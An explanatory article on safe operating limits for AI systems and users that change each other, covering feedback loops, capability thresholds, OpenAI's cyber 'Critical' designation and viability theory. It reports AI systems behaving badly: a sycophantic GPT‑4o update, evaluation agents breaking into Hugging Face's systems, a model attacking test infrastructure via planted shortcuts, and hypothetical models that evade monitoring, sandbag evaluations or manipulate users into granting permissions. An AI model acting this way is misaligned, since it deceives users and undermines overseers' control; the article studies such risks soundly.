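# Safe operating limits for AI systems and users that change each other

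## How AI systems and their users change each other, and what a limit consists of

In the study of artificial intelligence, co-evolution is a process in which an AI system and its users keep changing each other. The word comes from biology, where it describes species that shape one another's evolution, such as flowers and the insects that pollinate them. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a process in which people and algorithms "continuously influence each other". *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the word on a larger scale, modelling natural selection among lineages of AI systems that depend on human support to reproduce. A company that runs a chatbot deals with a narrower and quicker process, between a single deployed system and the people who use it.

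Co-evolution matters for safety because engineers usually establish that a machine is safe by testing it, and a test covers only the machine and its surroundings at the time. If the machine keeps changing after release, and its users change because of it, both can drift far from the tested conditions without anybody deciding that they should. Engineers usually handle changing conditions with an operating limit, which is a stated condition that a deployed system must stay within, along with a way to measure it and a response if the system crosses it. How to write such a limit for a system and users that change each other is an open question.

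### Once round the loop

Pedreschi and colleagues give the most space to recommender systems, which suggest songs, products or routes based on earlier choices. A music service, for example, records which songs a listener plays and which they skip. The company retrains its recommender on this record, so that songs resembling the played ones rank higher. The listener then picks from the new ranking the next time they open the app. The service records those picks too, and the company treats them as evidence of taste in the next round of training, although the previous ranking strongly influenced which songs the listener came across. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs alter the behaviour or data that later shape its outputs.

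In a loop of this kind, a system's predictions can produce the data used for its later predictions. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing in which officers go each day to the district with the highest predicted crime. They find crimes there partly because they are there, and their reports are used in the next prediction. After enough rounds, the simulated map of crime no longer resembles the historical one. Navigation apps change traffic itself rather than the records of it. In 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways.

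Librarians and television advertisers also influenced what people chose. Pedreschi and colleagues list several ways recommenders differ from them, including that platforms now record suggestions and choices, and that a company can retrain a recommender with little or no human oversight. Outside researchers do not know how often platforms retrain their recommenders. The data they can get typically show what users chose but not what was recommended to them beforehand, so the data cover only half of the feedback loop.

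### What changes in a chatbot, what changes in its users, and how fast

Language models and their users form the same kind of loop. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models it with three variables (human cognition, data quality and model capability). In its simple simulation, growing reliance on AI can tip the whole system into a poorer, less diverse state. This shows that such a decline is possible, but a simulation this simple is little evidence of how likely it is. It is easier to set limits by examining each channel separately, because the channels run at very different speeds.

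One way users change AI systems is through retraining. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, in its March 2026 version, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, while data from business customers is excluded by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Users also give simpler feedback through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, then a main ChatGPT model, added a training reward based on those buttons. The updated model was more agreeable, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy, the tendency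 to flatter and agree.

The fastest documented retraining is at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle for the company's coding model, Composer. Cursor gives users a checkpoint (a saved state of the model), converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the model and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. Cursor says this is unusual and that most other providers release a new named model every few months.

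Memory is a separate channel that can change how a chatbot behaves towards one person without changing the underlying model. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts that users mostly had to ask it to keep. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process introduced in April 2025 began to compile memories from past chats without any request, and the 2026 version also revises them over time. So a preference mentioned in passing can affect the next conversation. This feedback loop involves a single user, whereas retraining creates one that involves all users, so one person's thumbs-up can change the replies a stranger gets.

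The last channel is new versions and features. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in roughly its first year, each with new training. The product can also change without a new model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 paying users became able to have ChatGPT start a task whenever an email arrives, which changes the system's role in a person's day.

Using a chatbot may change what people believe, what they want, how much they rely on it and what they can still do without it. No release log records when these changes happen. A belief about a single fact can change in one conversation. Habits of reliance presumably take weeks or months to form, and a skill fades only after a stretch without practice, so a reasonable guess is that changes in users take anywhere from minutes to years. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for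 deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

These speeds matter because people have to notice a change before they can respond to it. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update on a Friday, altered the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Three days is fairly quick for a company to notice, argue and act, but Composer's fastest pace would produce fourteen checkpoints in that time. Rolling back the model also didn't reverse any effect the update had already had on people's beliefs or decisions.

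### The four parts of a limit

An operating limit has to specify what is measured, what range of values is permitted, who takes the measurement and when, and what happens at the edge of the range. A road speed limit, for example, applies to a car's speed and permits anything up to, say, 50 kilometres per hour. The police or a camera measure the speed at certain places and times, and a driver who exceeds the limit is fined.

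An aircraft's flight envelope is a more elaborate limit. It is the set of combinations of airspeed, altitude and load factor at which the aircraft can safely fly. The load factor *n* is lift divided by weight: 1 in straight and level flight, 2 in a level turn with the wings banked at 60 degrees. The stall speed, below which the wings no longer produce enough lift, grows with its square root:

$$V_{\text{stall}}(n) = V_{\text{stall}}(1)\,\sqrt{n}$$

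An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in straight flight stalls at about 141 knots in a level turn at a 60-degree bank. A speed of 120 knots is safe in straight flight but dangerous in that turn, so no single speed can serve as the limit. Instruments take measurements continuously, a warning alerts the pilot when the aircraft is close to a stall, and on some modern airliners the flight computers block commands that would cause one. These safeguards act before the aircraft crosses the limit, whereas a traffic fine comes after the violation.

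Chatbots look more like the aircraft, because the same encouraging reply may be harmless to someone with a passing question and harmful to someone who has spent months talking to the system about little else. Yet the limits that companies have applied to this sort of behaviour have tended to lack one part or another. Before the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI got good results from automated evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares the results. But no release test measured sycophancy, so the model had no permitted range to stay within, and the company overrode expert testers who had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction to a reply but doesn't measure anything about the following month.

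Cursor came closer to having a complete limit. At one stage, training had pushed Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. The share of replies with edits began to fall. This is drift, a gradual change in behaviour away from what the developers tested. Jackson and colleagues report that the team noticed the change through monitoring and then adjusted the reward. Cursor therefore had a measured quantity, people watching it and a response. The account gives no permitted range, so presumably someone looked at the curve and judged that it had dropped too far. That leaves a lot to one person's judgement when there is a new checkpoint every five hours.

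### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles state the conditions for safe use in a document called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard definition, taken from the engineering body SAE International: the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. These stated conditions are the first of the four parts of a limit, and the guidance in University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* covers the other three. The developer must also show that the vehicle drives safely within the conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver.

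In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the idea to AI in general, including chatbots. Without a defined domain, assessing the safety of a general-purpose model becomes intractable because it has so many possible applications, each with so many risks. Khlaaf also separates safety from whether a system does what its makers intend, because what they intend can itself be harmful. The distinction applies to feedback loops too, where a recommender may keep people listening, as its designers hoped, while their taste narrows.

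Defining the domain is difficult even for a car. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, and according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), experts traditionally write the domain description by hand early in development. But driving a car does not change the weather. A chatbot's domain would have to include assumptions about human behaviour, for example that users check important answers and have other people to turn to for advice, and the chatbot can change that behaviour. If its answers are usually right, people may well stop checking them. The system would then leave its domain because it had worked well, and nobody could identify an update as the cause.

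Detection is also harder, because no instrument measures reliance the way a car's sensor detects rain. Developers cannot easily reproduce the change in a laboratory either. Jackson and colleagues count the person directing Composer as part of its production environment, and say that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person. Memory further complicates testing, because a tester with a new account uses a different system from a user with two years of history. Even that user cannot see the full difference, because ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers may omit details the system can draw on, according to OpenAI.

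The standards by which people judge the system may also shift. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that objectives, deployment conditions, institutions and human expectations can all change together, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds laws and norms. The system may soon be running outside the domain that the operator wrote at launch, but if the operator rewrites the domain to match users as they now are, the limit will permit any change that has already happened.

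### Five approaches, and where each one puts the limit

Researchers and developers have tried to work around this in five ways. A capability threshold is a level of ability, measured by tests on the model, at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. Trajectory-based limits apply to how the system and its users change over time and where that change leads, and aim to keep some safe course of action open. Other proposals restrict how far a system may shift what its users want, compared with how those wants would otherwise have changed. Limits for society address effects that build up across many people and institutions, such as the gradual erosion of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 (cited in Lo and Zhao). In the fifth approach, the operator treats any limit as provisional and revises it while the system runs.

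The proposals differ mainly in what the limit should apply to: the model, the interaction, the user or society. (Revision during operation is about when to set a limit, and is compatible with any of these answers.) The choice matters because a system can pass at one level and fail at another. For example, Pedreschi and colleagues note that "people who bought this also bought" recommendations in online shops may widen the variety of things each customer buys while narrowing the variety that customers buy in total, as everyone drifts towards the same popular products. Such a system would meet a limit on narrowing each user's choices but breach one on narrowing the diversity of the whole market. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) found 144 studies of such effects, with terminology so fragmented that they had to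 sort the outcomes by level before comparing them.

The levels also differ in who can measure them. A developer can test a model in-house before anyone uses it. It needs records of real conversations to check interactions, and it has to follow people over time to check users, including what they do away from the product. For society as a whole, much of the necessary data belongs to other companies.

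## Fixed capability thresholds set before deployment

Toh and Jain note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that three leading developers have built safety policies around capability thresholds. These policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI applied the highest level of its framework to a model for the first time.

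### From a feared harm to a required safeguard

Setting a threshold begins with a threat model, which describes how a particular harm could happen and who would cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of its threat models concerns terrorists who would use a known biological or chemical weapon if they had the expertise to make one.

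The next step is to name the capability that would remove that obstacle. Here it is the ability to meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) create a known threat. OpenAI compares this help with what the novice could have got from the tools available in 2021. A model that only repeats textbook chemistry therefore doesn't meet the threshold, and the threshold doesn't rise as everyday AI tools improve.

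OpenAI's biological evaluations cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and check whether a model can work with outside tools, for instance to order materials online. The testers try to get everything out of the model that a determined attacker could. They use a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings, with the best available scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may later find a way to get more out of it.

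Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets beforehand to signal that the model may have reached the capability level being tested. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming (deliberate attempts by experts to make a system do harm). It then makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, not only the test scores, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

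The last step is the response, which depends on the level. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. OpenAI argues that its safeguards are adequate in a Safeguards Report. For example, it might argue that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. This report accompanies a Capabilities Report on the test results, a pairing that OpenAI notes parallels Anthropic's policy.

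A capability threshold therefore has all four parts of an operating limit: a measured ability, a permitted range below the trigger, a developer who tests before release, and a response. It differs from a flight envelope in that a developer whose model crosses a threshold can usually continue under stricter conditions, while a pilot at the edge of the envelope has to turn back.

### Astra and the Critical level

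A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, with suitable tools and no human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

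In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

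Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI also cited a recent incident in which its agents, during a cyber evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

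Under the new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

OpenAI made the designation final on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser,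 it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This evidence is impressive, but it doesn't quite match the wording of the threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system was enough, and it cautiously decided that it was. A written definition probably could not have removed the need for that judgement.

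### What the designation changed

Two days later OpenAI released the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) described as the most capable it had broadly deployed. OpenAI restricted what users could do with it. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version would help with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but would not create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first, with wider defensive use to follow through the Daybreak Blue programme. In November OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that only selected customers of another tier, Daybreak Red, could use it at first.

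Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistake ordinary users' legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even in work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may then have to review the flagged action, while a task running through the API stops.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers, such as automated classifiers, to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse. In another test, OpenAI planted shortcuts around very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT‑5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These figures come from OpenAI's own simulations, with production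 safeguards off or only observing.

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework is less clear. The 2025 version required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It paused some of the work but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. On 18 August it was still promising to revise the framework. On 28 August it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it published the designation and described the safeguards that such a model needs.

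OpenAI was still working out the standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it, which advance commitments are supposed to prevent. This doesn't show that the safeguards are inadequate. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic had already objected that the new version gave no level of assurance for most safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". The framework requires OpenAI to choose a measure of success for each safeguard, but lets the company decide for each release how much success is enough.

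### Where influence on users fits

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category until April 2025, when it updated its safety framework and removed the category (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A risk must now meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the capability behind it. The harm must also be severe, new in the sense that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

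OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It handles them through rules on how its models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It did not say which criterion persuasion fails. The last, which requires harm to be immediate or irreversible, seems the most likely, since a chatbot that shifts people's opinions over a year does no damage that anyone feels at once, and opinions can in principle shift back. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the whole approach because it covers only specific, named and measurable risks.

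Harmful manipulation reappears in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets three capability tiers each for cyber offence, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is more useful than testing a model beforehand, because many of the risks are influence operations, meaning organised campaigns to sway public opinion.

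Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The two companies disagree about whether influence is an ability that a developer can test in advance. Both are partly right, because a laboratory can measure how far a model moves someone's opinion in one conversation, but how much harm follows depends on who deploys the model, how many people they reach, and how long the influence continues.

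Even a good test of persuasion would miss much of what happens between a chatbot and its regular users. These policies mainly address people using a model to manipulate others, but a user can stop checking answers or lose a skill without anyone intending it. Such harms can build up without any jump in capability. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT‑4o update in the same month as its revised framework, and none of the three categories that remained on the framework's list (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself) would have caught the problem, because agreeing with users doesn't make a model more capable in those areas.

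### Why developers use thresholds anyway

For harms that do depend on a jump in capability, the main advantage of thresholds is that they can trigger safeguards before anyone is harmed. Experts testing OpenAI's Astra under controlled conditions found that it could break into a hardened browser, and OpenAI added safeguards before releasing the model to the public. A limit based on observed harm would have applied only after someone was hurt. This is a strong reason to prefer thresholds wherever a single failure could kill thousands of people.

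Outsiders can also check the results. Two laboratories with access to the same model can run the same test and compare scores, which is much harder to do for a claim about how a product affects its users over several years. In practice, outsiders depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI has committed to using independent evaluators when it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such evaluators are "available and feasible". For Astra, it said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

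A company can also commit itself before it knows which model will be affected. The wording of the Critical cyber level dates from April 2025 or earlier, well before Astra, so OpenAI could not easily redefine the level once the results came in. The safeguards required at that level are easier to change than its definition. Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower them if another developer releases a model of similar capability without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI's commitment still depends partly on what its rivals do.

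Testers need to know very little about users to apply a capability threshold. They assume a skilled and determined attacker, turn off the model's refusals, and measure what the model can do. They don't have to predict whether people will trust the model or how their habits will change. This simplification is sensible for weapons, because a single malicious user may be enough to cause the harm. It fails when the harm comes from gradual changes in how millions of well-meaning users behave.

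The frameworks allow for some change after the first test. OpenAI applies its framework again when an update increases capability by an unexpectedly large amount, or when new features make the earlier reports out of date. On 29 September, for example, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. OpenAI's later statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out different protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. Retraining on users' conversations is harder to address with a test before release, because it can change a model in many small steps.

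### Nobody knows the threshold for loss of control

Fixed capability thresholds work best when experts can identify which ability would make a harm possible. They can do this fairly well for hacking, but the link between ability and harm is much less certain for loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found that researchers disagree on what "loss of control" means. Some definitions require a system more intelligent than humans, while another requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some imply that the loss is permanent, and others allow for recovery. The report therefore distinguishes three degrees: deviations, which are fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and strict loss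 of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues sort the outcomes but decline to name the capabilities that would produce them, because they think the role of capabilities and propensities (what a system tends to do) is too poorly understood. They also leave open where any threshold should lie and how capabilities combine. This gap is serious because a model might be moderately good at planning, hacking and deceiving its overseers, and stay below the threshold for each, yet combine all three to do something that no single test had measured. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar hypothesis, that intelligence, the means to act on the world and goals of a system's own are manageable in pairs but dangerous when all three are present.

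Stix and colleagues propose limiting what surrounds the model instead. They recommend examining where a system will run and for what purpose, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. For example, an assistant that drafts email replies needs to read the inbox but doesn't need to send anything. An operator can enforce this limit today without knowing how capable the assistant is.

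Permissions have their own weakness, because users can grant more of them. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed people into doing so. Users may also do so without being manipulated. Someone whose assistant has drafted good replies for six months will probably be tempted to let it send them.

A defender of thresholds could reply, as OpenAI's practice suggests, that a company doesn't need to know exactly where the danger begins if it sets the threshold well below any level where it might plausibly begin. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, and it took the first precautions for Astra on that basis. OpenAI's framework also addresses one of the combinations of capabilities that worry critics. A model that is skilled at hacking and can act alone for long periods might escape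 the company's own monitoring, so a High rating in any tracked category triggers a separate report on safeguards against a misaligned model.

This reply is convincing for cybersecurity, where a company can see a model approaching the threshold. It is weaker for loss of control, because a safety margin only helps on a scale that someone has chosen to measure. OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory, and each tier combines several abilities. The middle one describes a model that matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can also reliably evade detection. It isn't clear where a model belongs if it does the first very well and the second badly. A model that can evade detection might also deliberately do badly on the test. OpenAI's answer is to look for methods that overcome this, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.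 Deciding how cautious to be involves the same uncertainty that the safety margin was meant to cover.

### A ceiling on capability

Under the frameworks described so far, better safeguards can always justify a more capable model. The SAFE AI Operating Point instead sets a limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever its safeguards and whoever its users would be. As Toh and Jain describe it, the proposal rests on the claim that a capability threshold alone won't stop an AI system from going rogue. It sets the limit along five dimensions: capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics.

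Below the boundary, Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, running from open educational models to frontier systems that only vetted organisations can use. They grade each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest grade on any of these decides the tier:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{capability}},\ T_{\text{autonomy}},\ T_{\text{field}},\ T_{\text{use}})$$

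The autonomy scale, the most useful addition here, runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment. Level 3 covers systems that work for long periods with delegated authority to act in the outside world. Turning a chatbot into an always-on agent could move it up the scale without any change to the model. Toh and Jain would then tighten access, even if its test scores stayed the same.

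Taking the maximum, however, puts a system with middling grades on all four counts in the middle tier, even if the combination is more dangerous than any one of them. So the rule doesn't resolve the question that Stix and colleagues left open. Setting the number wrong also does more harm with a ceiling than with an ordinary threshold. A developer that sets an ordinary threshold too low pays for safeguards it didn't need. If a regulator sets a ceiling too low, everyone loses the benefits of the forbidden systems, and if the regulator sets it too high, the ceiling prevents nothing.

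### A required ratio of safety to capability

Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a moving limit in 2024, called the AI‑45° Law. Sun and colleagues describe it using a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. In their proposal, a developer should keep its models close to the diagonal, so that each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. (Sun and colleagues call this "coevolution", but they mean that a model's capability and safety evolve together, not a system and its users.) Short departures from the line are tolerable, but staying below it increases the risk of catastrophe, and rising above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily.

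The diagonal comes with two kinds of warning. Yellow lines are early signs that capability has begun to outpace safety. Red lines mark irreversible, catastrophic risks, and developers must never cross them, whatever the balance between the two scores. Sun and colleagues need these fixed lines because a ratio alone would permit any level of capability as long as the safety score rose with it.

They also plot leading models from several companies and find that capability scores are well ahead of safety scores. That fits their argument, but the size of the gap depends on the tests. A model that scores 80 on capability and 60 on safety is below the diagonal. If the evaluators switch to an easier safety test on which the same, unchanged model scores 80, it is on the diagonal. An angle of 45 degrees is meaningful only once people agree how much safety should count as equal to one unit of capability,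 and there is no natural way to convert between the two.

The idea is still useful for tracking a trend, because a company that used the same tests every year could see whether its safety work was falling behind. But the two scores it compared would both measure only the model, so neither would change if users stopped checking the model's answers between tests.

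## Limits on the path of the interaction

A limit that covers users has to follow them and the system over time. Control engineers, who design the software that flies aircraft and moves robots, have long set such limits. They check whether a machine is in trouble now and whether it can still avoid trouble from its current state. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car approaching a traffic jam. If the car accelerates, it won't hit anything for the next few seconds, but it may get too close for even full braking to stop it in time.

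Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 75 metres to stop. If it can't change lanes, it is safe at 80 metres from the jam, but at 70 metres it is certain to crash, even though it is undamaged and driving normally at both distances.

Bajcsy and Fisac argue that conversations can go wrong in the same way. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot recommends taking a bowl. That reply hurts nobody, but the child soon puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A reviewer who judged each reply separately might well approve all of them. A chatbot that looked ahead would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

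### The failure set and the safe set

To write a limit of this kind, engineers first describe the state, meaning the facts about the system, the user and the world that determine what can happen next. The car's state has to include its speed, because its position alone doesn't determine whether it can stop in time. The failure set contains the states that count as unacceptable harm, such as those in which the car has hit something. The safe set contains the states from which some available course of action keeps the system out of the failure set permanently. The car at 70 metres is in neither set, because it hasn't crashed but can no longer avoid crashing.

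The mathematics comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin began developing in the 1970s. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) had in mind economies and other large social systems, where nobody can predict the future or fully describe how the parts affect each other. Optimal control, the usual method for choosing a course of action, scores every possible course and selects the best. Aubin pointed out that this requires a decision-maker, information about the future and a plan fixed at the outset. Viability theory only identifies courses that stay within given constraints at every moment. This suits chatbots quite well, since no company can forecast a person's next year of conversations, but a company may be able to list some outcomes it has to prevent.

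Aubin and Frankowska (1992), in *Set-Valued Analysis, Viability Theory and Partial Differential Inclusions*, call the safe set the viability kernel. If *K* is the set of permitted states (everything outside the failure set), the kernel is

$$\text{Viab}(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \text{some course starting at } x_0 \text{ stays in } K \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

The kernel can be empty. In that case the system will fail sooner or later, wherever it starts and whatever anyone does.

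Their opening example has one consumer and one scarce good. Consumption *x* grows in proportion to itself, a price *u* slows it down, and the price cannot change faster than a fixed rate *c*:

$$x' = a x - u, \qquad |u'| \le c, \qquad 0 \le x \le b$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 1, *c* = 1 and the supply *b* = 2. If the price starts at zero, it can rise fast enough to keep consumption within the supply only if consumption starts at about 0.86 or less. A consumer who starts at 1.5 is well within the supply, but the price cannot rise fast enough to keep them there.

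Aubin and Frankowska also describe a heavy solution, which keeps the price constant until consumption reaches the edge of the safe set, then raises it as fast as the rules allow. Aubin saw two ways for a system to survive at the boundary of the permitted region, which are to find a control that pushes it back inside or to enlarge the region. Enlarging the region is tempting for a company because, unlike an engineer facing a traffic jam, it can always relax a limit that it wrote itself.

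In 1982, Aubin thought it was too early to apply viability theory in engineering. The 2011 book *Viability Theory*, by Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, applied it to computing safe flight envelopes, landing aircraft and managing renewable resources.

### A user whose reliance is growing

This example uses invented numbers. Let *x* be the share of a chatbot's answers that a user acts on without checking, and suppose *x* must stay at or below 0.80. Each week *x* grows by *v*, the drift. The chatbot can slow this growth, perhaps by showing its sources more often or asking the user to try a task first, but habits change slowly, so it can cut *v* by at most 0.02 a week. It can stop the growth but can't reverse it.

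Two users have a reliance of 0.70. One has a drift of 0.10. Even if the chatbot starts reducing that drift immediately, the next four weeks add 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, so reliance exceeds the limit in the second week and ends at 0.90. The other user has a drift of 0.04, so reliance grows by 0.02 in the next week and stops at 0.72. Both users' reliance, *x*, is below the limit today, but only the user with the slower drift is in the safe set.

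The safe set has a simple formula here. If the drift is 0.02 × *k*, where *k* is a whole number, then the fastest possible cuts still leave 0.01 × *k*(*k* − 1) of further growth. The state is safe when

$$x + 0.01\,k(k-1) \le 0.80, \qquad k = v / 0.02$$

| Weekly drift *v* | Growth still to come, with the fastest cuts | Highest safe reliance *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
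| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A company that monitored only *x* would misjudge which users are at risk. Someone at 0.79 with a drift of 0.02 is safe, while someone at 0.62 with a drift of 0.10 will cross the limit whatever the chatbot does. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would protect everyone with a drift of up to 0.10, but it would also restrict all the users who have settled safely between 0.60 and 0.80.

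The safe set also depends on what the chatbot can do. If it could cut the drift by 0.04 a week, the user with a reliance of 0.70 and a drift of 0.10 would be safe after all, because their reliance would stop rising at 0.78. A company that finds quicker ways to reduce reliance can therefore make more users safe without changing the limit.

This approach makes measurement harder because the company needs to know the user's drift, *v*, as well as their reliance, *x*, and a small error matters. If the company believes that a user at 0.70 has a drift of 0.06, it expects reliance to stop growing at 0.76. If the drift is actually 0.08, reliance reaches 0.82.

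### The human–AI game

The reliance example represents the user as a number that drifts, which leaves out the choices real users make. Bajcsy and Fisac account for these choices by modelling the interaction as a game between the AI system and the person.

One definition of safety is the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, as distinct from their values. Mathematically, values go into the objective that the system tries to maximise, so more of one thing can make up for less of another. Needs are constraints that must hold at all times, and no amount of helpfulness makes up for breaking one. A chatbot that gave someone excellent advice for a year and then financially ruined them with one bad investment tip would be unsafe, even though it did well on average.

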